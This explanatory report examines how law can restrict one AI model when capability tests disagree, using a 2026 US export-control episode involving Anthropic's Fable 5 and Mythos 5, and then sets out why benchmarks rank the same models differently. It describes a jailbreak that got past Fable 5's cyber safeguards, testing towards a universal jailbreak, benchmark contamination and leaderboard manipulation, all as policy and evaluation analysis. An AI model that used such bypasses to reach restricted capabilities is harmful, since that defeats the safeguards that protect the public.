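# Restricting a single AI model by law when capability tests disagree

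## What is a model-specific restriction, and what must it prove?

A model-specific restriction is a legal order or rule that limits the release, sale or use of one named AI model. In the best-known case, the US government put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export control on June 12, 2026, while the company's other models stayed on sale. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export control powers against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable of its day).

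Governments considering such orders face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but serious harm may occur while they wait for firm evidence. Restricting a single model adds another difficulty, because tests of dangerous abilities often rank models differently. The restricted developer can usually find a test on which a competitor did just as well. How much that matters depends on exactly what the government has claimed about the model.

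### How testers measure a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. Cybench, for example, has 40 professional-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A model's score is the share it solves.

A capability ranking orders models by their scores on one benchmark or on several combined. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to selected partners in April 2026. It was about seven months ahead of the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The 90% confidence intervals overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and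 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, so the order of the two models is still somewhat uncertain.

Scores also depend on elicitation, which is how hard testers work to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, limits each task in one of its cyber test suites to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, under this limit, succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, which would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. When the testers removed the limit, the same model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

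*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A clean success on a test shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only show that the testers gave it too small a budget or a weak scaffold (the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts).

A safeguard is a measure that stops users from reaching a model's dangerous ability. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

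A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found one for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unlock a specific behaviour, to universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), tells officials to set a threshold for cyber ability through a classified benchmarking process. The Director of the National Security Agency then decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". Developers also set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts them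 where access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". Setting a threshold under that definition requires first deciding what existing tools can do.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of these tests measure capability, which is what a model can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still produce worse ones because it favours workers of a certain age or gender.

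The two also behave differently as quantities. In the standard statistical model of test results, the probability that a system with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty *b* is

σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and *a* sets how steeply it climbs. More ability always helps. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success peaks inside a band and drops off on both sides. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless system and an overcautious one both choose badly. The team tested six families of language models and predicted their behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone.

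The distinction between capability and propensity matters to a regulator because safeguards work partly on propensity. Training a model to decline hacking requests changes what it tends to do but may leave its ability to hack intact, and a jailbreak can restore access to that ability. Classifiers sit outside the model and change neither its tendencies nor its abilities. An order that names "the model" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it means the underlying system, which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, or the product with its safeguards on, which differs between the two.

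### Forms that a restriction can take

The law firm Steptoe says that once a model falls under export control, a company must get a federal licence before providing it to a foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States. The law counts a foreign national's access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

A government can instead delay a release. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give federal agencies access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a delay under the framework formally depends on the developer's consent.

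Another option is to limit access to approved users. At the end of June 2026, the US government was deciding which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*).

A procurement ban is milder for the public because it stops government bodies from buying a model but doesn't restrict private customers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic comes close to one, though it concerns the whole company. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that the Pentagon official Emil Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

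A recall, which takes a model off the market after release, is among the most severe restrictions. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*).

The legal form of a restriction is a poor guide to its practical effect. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic therefore treated the order as a recall and objected to it on that basis.

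### Three claims about a dangerous model

Officials who want to restrict one model can assert at least three different things about it:

1. The model can do a dangerous thing (the danger claim).
2. It is more dangerous than models that remain unrestricted (the comparison claim).
3. Its safeguards are weaker than theirs (the safeguards claim).

Public argument tends to run these together, and conflicting rankings do not hurt them equally.

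The claim that a model is dangerous needs a demonstration. UK AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both models can therefore take over the simulated network, even if another benchmark ranks GPT-5.5 higher. The test's design does raise a real doubt about the danger claim, because the simulated networks are small and undefended and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. UK AISI says its results do not show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems.

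Rankings matter most for the comparison claim, which is itself a ranking. To support it, testers have to run the restricted model and its unrestricted competitors on the same tasks with comparable elicitation. Even then, the ranking can depend on which ability they test, so a regulator who calls one model more dangerous has to specify the ability. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two had not shown this gap because both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI thought the size of the advance in finding weaknesses was unclear. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

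Anthropic's reply to the June order disputed the comparison claim. Anthropic said that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and Anthropic said that every model it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. If the results are right, this particular jailbreak gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. They do not show that the underlying model is ordinary, and Anthropic says in the same post that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. So although the order covered both models, the comparison claim looks strong for Mythos 5, based on Anthropic's own statement,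 and weak for Fable 5, based on the evidence in Amazon's report.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a good reason to be cautious about always requiring a regulator to prove marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other available tools. Models without sufficient safeguards are already in wide circulation, so if each new model only has to be no worse than the worst of them, progressively more dangerous models will pass. The paper accepts comparing a model with standard tools such as internet searches, but not with every other model on the market.

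A regulator that takes that advice and relies on the danger claim alone may still have to compare models. If the claim is true of five models, it is a reason to restrict all five, and a regulator that restricts only one has to explain why the other four stay on sale. This problem disappears only if a single model has the ability. Other proposals write the ranking into the rule. China's draft export controls of October 2026 target "top-ranked foundation models", in the words of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A regulator can apply such a rule only once there is an agreed ranking.

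Evidence for the safeguards claim must show how often models refuse harmful requests, and how much skill and time an attacker needs to get past their defences. Capability scores are nearly irrelevant. A single jailbreak proves that one model's safeguards have a flaw, but it doesn't show that they are weaker than its competitors' unless those models have been attacked with the same effort. In Fable 5's case, the available comparisons favoured the developer, Anthropic, which was also their source. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of attack by outside and internal testers had produced no universal jailbreak, and that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model. It later said that CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government's public complaint was about the company's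 conduct, which model benchmarks cannot settle. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities.

Rankings of safeguards also conflict. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers' models on their responses to harmful requests, with higher scores for safer behaviour. On direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm, Google's models came first with 97.2 and Anthropic's fifth with 94.4. The wider grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk also covers requests specific enough to be of practical use to an attacker. On that grade, Anthropic's models came first with 85.7 and Google's fifth with 60.9. These tests measure propensity, meaning whether a model goes along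 with a request. A model could do well on them and still be poor at resisting a determined jailbreaker, or the reverse.

### How much proof the law asks for

The amount of evidence the law requires depends on the decision. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant must usually show that a claim is more likely true than not. An American police officer needs far less than that to stop someone briefly, only a reasonable suspicion based on specific facts. Administrative law, which governs most orders by government agencies, mostly requires a reasoned explanation that connects the evidence to the decision, rather than a particular degree of proof. An agency can give such an explanation while experts still disagree. But if it restricts a model for being more dangerous than its competitors, it must address the tests on which those competitors did just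 as well.

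## What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and had switched both off by the night of Friday, June 12. The Commerce Department withdrew its order restricting the models eighteen days after issuing it. Most accounts come from Anthropic, administration officials, and unnamed sources close to one or the other, all of whom have a stake in the episode. The accounts mostly agree on the dates but disagree about what the government knew on June 12 and how Anthropic responded.

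### One model, two products

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Its classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a rival model on its answers (distillation). The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. In its launch post, Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the others Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and patch flaws in their software before attackers discover them.

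Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic advertised as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". The case for selling Fable 5 to everyone depended on those safeguards, and Anthropic published several tests of them at launch. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, though nobody in that test tried to evade the safeguards. It also complied with none of the single harmful requests that an outside partner sent, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

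The same post, which Anthropic published three days before the order, disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing. The developer's disclosure is probably the best public evidence for the government's later worry.

Anthropic's side says that the government knew about the release in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials of the release several times and that they did not object. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the deployment. But the sources who spoke to Lawrence recalled a clear warning from officials that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order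 on AI.

### A quarrel older than the jailbreak

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The two then quarrelled over access to Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. These included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington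 Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

This history may explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The jailbreak can't explain that, because Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable 5's defences therefore gave officials no new reason to restrict Mythos 5, but a worry about who had access to Mythos 5 would have.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

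Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards while stress-testing it in its first days on the market, and they promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with the White House. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he did so during a call scheduled about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Jassy then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and stressed that the cyber abilities of all frontier models were a concern, including those from other labs.

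Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a false alarm, which makes its warning somewhat more credible. But Jassy warned about the whole industry, and the order that followed applied to only one company. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday morning senior officials met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". The check must have been quick, because only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the order.

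An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls that together included about half a dozen senior officials, among them Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and did not pose the same risk as a jailbreak that removed every guardrail, but he did not persuade the officials. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had shut off access by about 10 p.m.

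David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, gave the administration's account that weekend. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei had refused, and the administration had reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Lawrence that the company never refused to fix anything and that in the first call officials gave no details and only demanded that it take Fable 5 down. In both accounts, Anthropic declined to pull the model voluntarily on Friday afternoon. It remains unclear whether officials had told the company enough for it to fix the problem instead.

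### What the letter left unexplained

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. But Reuters, which also saw a copy, reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

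The two reports are consistent if Lutnick named a kind of harm that export control law allows the department to act against but gave no facts tying it to these models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports this reading. It says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had to infer which report prompted the order.

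The order concerned foreign military intelligence, but it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the shutdown that followed cut off Americans too. Axios' *Scoop* (June 27, 2026) describes developers whose automated work stopped halfway through a task and companies that rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

Six days after the order, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing facts. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requests the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of those who prepared them. It also asks whether only one developer or model had the dangerous capability, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. Anyone challenging a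 regulator who relies on the comparison claim would ask similar questions.

### Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply

According to Anthropic, the vulnerabilities Fable 5 found for Amazon's researchers were minor, relatively simple and already known, and the model wrote exploit code for one of them.

As well as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, Anthropic names its own Claude Opus 4.8 among the less capable models that found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. For the single exploit demonstration it lists eight models, which were all the models it tested:

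- five of its own (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8)
- two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5)
- Kimi K2.7

If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service that wanted this particular help could have got it from a model that stayed on sale.

Even the small Haiku 4.5 can do this task, so the task is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. The results are therefore not evidence that the nine models are equally capable overall.

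The comparison has smaller problems too. A model can find a flaw more easily when the tester already knows which code contains it, and Anthropic names the models without giving the prompts, tools or number of attempts each one got. Amazon's report also records only what its researchers got Fable 5 to produce, so someone with more time or worse intentions might have got further with the same bypass.

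Anthropic's answer to that last worry relies on how it sets its classifiers. They block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders make. They also block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak can therefore get responses to requests in the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, without reaching the behaviour that Anthropic most wants to stop. Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. This reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic itself decides where the margin ends.

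Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had obtained exactly the kind of help that defenders need from AI. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Many people in the industry had a stake in the outcome because they want these tools for their own work, but they were also the people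 best able to judge whether the vulnerabilities were serious.

Officials told Lawrence that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. One side could be wrong, or they could be describing different evidence, because Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, while the officials spoke of six companies. The public evidence supports Anthropic's description of Amazon's report but includes almost nothing about what the other five companies found.

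### The government's reasons

The administration first cited danger as its reason for the restriction. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of June 12, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This argument requires only that the model could seriously damage unprepared systems, not that it ranks above other models. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 is strong evidence that it could do such damage.

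Asked a day later why the government had left other companies alone, an administration official said that their models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, Axios reported. The official said anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The official named no test, but Anthropic had published the same ranking itself. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) is more cautious. It says that Mythos and Fable "might currently be" the most capable at this kind of work, but that more sophisticated scaffolds, the software around a model, give other models similar abilities, and that other frontier models are probably no more than a few months behind. If a competitor can reach the bar by improving its scaffold, the bar is hard to apply to models alone.

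For Fable 5, the comparison claim also depends on the safeguards claim, because the public product was above the Mythos bar only if users could get past the safeguards to the underlying model. *AISN #75* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) gives a fair account of this argument, which is the government's best. Anthropic had itself decided that the version without safeguards posed too great a cyber risk for public release. If people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, the public had access to what Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. On this view, the jailbreak by Amazon's researchers matters even though they found only minor vulnerabilities, because they got through within days on a model with hundreds of millions of potential users.

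The weak point is the word "easily". Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable and that it aimed to keep them narrow or make them hard to produce, which is compatible with Amazon's finding. To show that the safeguards had failed, the government needed evidence that the bypass extended to serious attacks, or that attackers could produce such bypasses with little effort. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak is relevant, but Anthropic summarised it in one line and didn't say how close the testers came.

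Officials also blamed the company's behaviour. The senior official who spoke to Lawrence of "recklessness" said that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the concerns and had damaged the government's trust in it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". A developer's conduct does affect risk, because users can exploit a flaw for longer if the company is slow to fix it. But if the source is right, the same model with the same flaw would have stayed on the market had Anthropic been more cooperative. In that case, the order looks more like a response to how Anthropic dealt with officials in an afternoon of phone calls than a finding about the model.

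The administration later changed its position. On June 19, President Trump said that he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" after the order, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). By September, Lutnick was describing the company as "back on the right side". Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) attributes part of the earlier clash to personality differences.

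### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington on the weekend after the order and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think no developer can build those today, so applying this demand consistently would have required the government to restrict every frontier model.

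The first relief came on June 26, and it went to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's new letter dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach users whom the government wants to exclude, and Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list at any time. (On the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration had approved.)

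Fable 5 stayed off, so Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the models rather than what they could do, because it could check a list of organisations but not the general public. Axios reported on June 27 that some agencies had already decided Fable 5 could safely return, while the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree.

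On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that he cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, and adds that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the withdrawal letter cites commitments by Anthropic, mostly about its future conduct: to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet them or circumstances changed.

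Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to jailbreaks in general. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

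### The later official explanation

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest public defence of the order on July 14, when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. When a member asked about reports that Jassy's warning had prompted the order, Kessler would not confirm or deny them, but said "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that no such review was necessary for an is-informed letter, in which Commerce tells a particular company that it needs an export licence.

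*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. That goal is reasonable, but it suggests that the standards did not yet exist when Commerce issued the order.

When committee members pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards is therefore more important than it first seems. That view comes from a paraphrase by Anthropic, an interested party, which says it covers both the original and new safeguards. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, CAISI may have tested them after June 12, and safeguards can be extraordinarily strong and still not strong enough for a model this capable. But to defend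 the order on the safeguards claim, the government would have to show what CAISI had found by the afternoon of June 12.

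## Why do benchmarks rank the same models differently?

Officials who set a capability threshold at the level of Mythos also have to choose a test to measure it. This choice matters because two competent teams can test the same two models and rank them in opposite orders. Sometimes this happens by chance, sometimes because each model is better at different tasks, and sometimes because of how the testers scored or combined the results.

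### Small samples

Suppose model A solves 71 of 100 tasks and model B solves 68 of another 100 tasks of the same kind. The testers could have written many other tasks, so each score depends partly on which ones they happened to write. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For the difference between two independent scores it is

√(0.71 × 0.29/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100) ≈ 0.065,

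or 6.5 percentage points. A's lead is three points, less than half a standard error. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −10 to +16 points, so B may well be the better model. To establish a three-point lead this way, testers would need about 1,800 tasks per model. Cybench has 40.

Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the error in comparing them. A batch with many hard tasks lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared effect. The difference then depends only on the tasks that one model solves and the other fails. If both models solve 66 of the 100 tasks and both fail 27, while A alone solves 5 and B alone solves 2, the scores are still 71 and 68, but the standard error of the difference falls to 2.6 points.

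Even then, the order isn't established. The evidence is now the seven tasks that only one model solved, five by A and two by B, and a fair coin gives at least five heads in seven tosses 23% of the time. A three-task lead would be strongest if A solved three tasks that B failed and B solved none that A failed. But a fair coin gives three heads in three tosses 12.5% of the time, so even that lead can't meet the usual 5% standard.

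*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) applies pairing to a whole leaderboard. Testers repeatedly draw a new set of prompts from the original ones, score neighbouring models on the same draw, and count how often their order holds. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ran a similar check on eight models ranked by how consistently they extracted the same structure from a prompt. The two worst models kept their places in 86% and 99% of draws, the top two in 68%, and the middle four in only 27% to 48%. The study used only 3 to 22 prompts per model, so the exact percentages won't carry over to larger benchmarks. But any ranking is most stable where scores are far apart, and the leading models are often close together, so a benchmark can identify a clearly weak model without settling which model is best.

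The usual formulas can also understate the uncertainty. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a warning by Bowyer and colleagues that standard error estimates can mislead when a benchmark has only a few hundred items. Many cyber benchmarks have fewer.

### Tasks that measure different abilities

Adding more tasks won't reconcile two benchmarks' rankings if the benchmarks measure different things. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, warns that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to policy that lacks robust evidence.

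One way to check validity is to see whether tests of the same ability rank models alike. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Take five models that two tests rank identically except that the top two swap places. Then ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Kendall's tau, a similar measure, subtracts the share of pairs in opposite orders from the share in the same order, which gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Both numbers look like strong agreement, yet the tests disagree about which model is best.

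In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure. Two reasoning tests often agreed with each other no more than with a knowledge test. The capability tests seem to measure much the same general ability whatever their labels, so a high "reasoning" score is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

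Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often showed little or no agreement with other tests of the same concept, whether that was refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless ones. This makes it less surprising that Google and Anthropic ranked in opposite order on two grades for chemical and biological requests. Desai and colleagues do not blame bad test design for the disagreement, since a concept like refusal may have several distinct parts.

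The study's results probably overstate how well tests agree about the leading models. The open models in the sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Almost any hard test will put the largest above the smallest, but a regulator is usually comparing a few models near the top. The study also left out tasks with more than one exchange, so its results don't cover long cyber operations.

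Individual tests can measure the wrong thing too. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests better than their rankings on other bias tests.

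UK AISI had a similar problem with Cooling Tower, a simulated network it built to test attacks on industrial control systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model failed to complete the attack, but that it got stuck on the ordinary office-computing sections. Its failure therefore showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

### Test answers in the training data

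Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where benchmark questions and their solutions often end up. A model that has memorised an answer gets credit for an ability it may not have, a problem researchers call contamination.

A little contamination can change a ranking. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's 100 tasks unaided, and its training data contained the answers to 10 of them. It would have solved about six of those anyway, so contamination adds about four points, more than A's lead over B. If every model has memorised the same answers, weaker models gain most and the scores move closer together. If only one model has memorised them, it can rank above a better model.

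Rerunning the test or adding more tasks from the same public source won't remove this error. Testers can instead write new tasks of the same kind and keep them private. If a model's lead shrinks sharply on the new tasks, memorization is a likely explanation.

Developers can also raise a score without seeing the answers, by training a model for a particular style of test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a student to the SAT, the American college admissions exam. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own index can overestimate models trained this way. It also warns that developers may publish only their best results, and it tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

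### Scoring rules

Two testers can rank the same models differently on the same tasks if they count success differently. Mercor, which makes a benchmark of professional work, gave each model four attempts per task (Mercor, 2026). GPT-6 Astra came first, with 56.3%, when a task counted only if all four attempts succeeded. When one success in four was enough, it ranked below other models whose success rates on single attempts were similar. An employer would probably care more about the first result, while the second is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

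Rankings also depend on how answers are marked. Some benchmarks use multiple choice, some check a written answer for an exact match, and some have another AI model grade it. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a marking format predicted whether two benchmarks would rank models alike about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they separated only AI-graded tests from all the others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer helped. Two AI-graded tests may therefore agree largely because an AI graded both. An AI grader can also mark the same answer differently on different runs, which adds noise that readers can't detect from a leaderboard with one run per prompt.

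Some leaderboards, such as LMArena, rely on votes from users who see answers from two models and pick the better one. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports that changing under 1% of the votes can put a different model first. The researchers chose which votes to change, so the result is mainly a warning about manipulation. Changing the same number of votes at random would normally have much less effect.

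### Combining tests into one number

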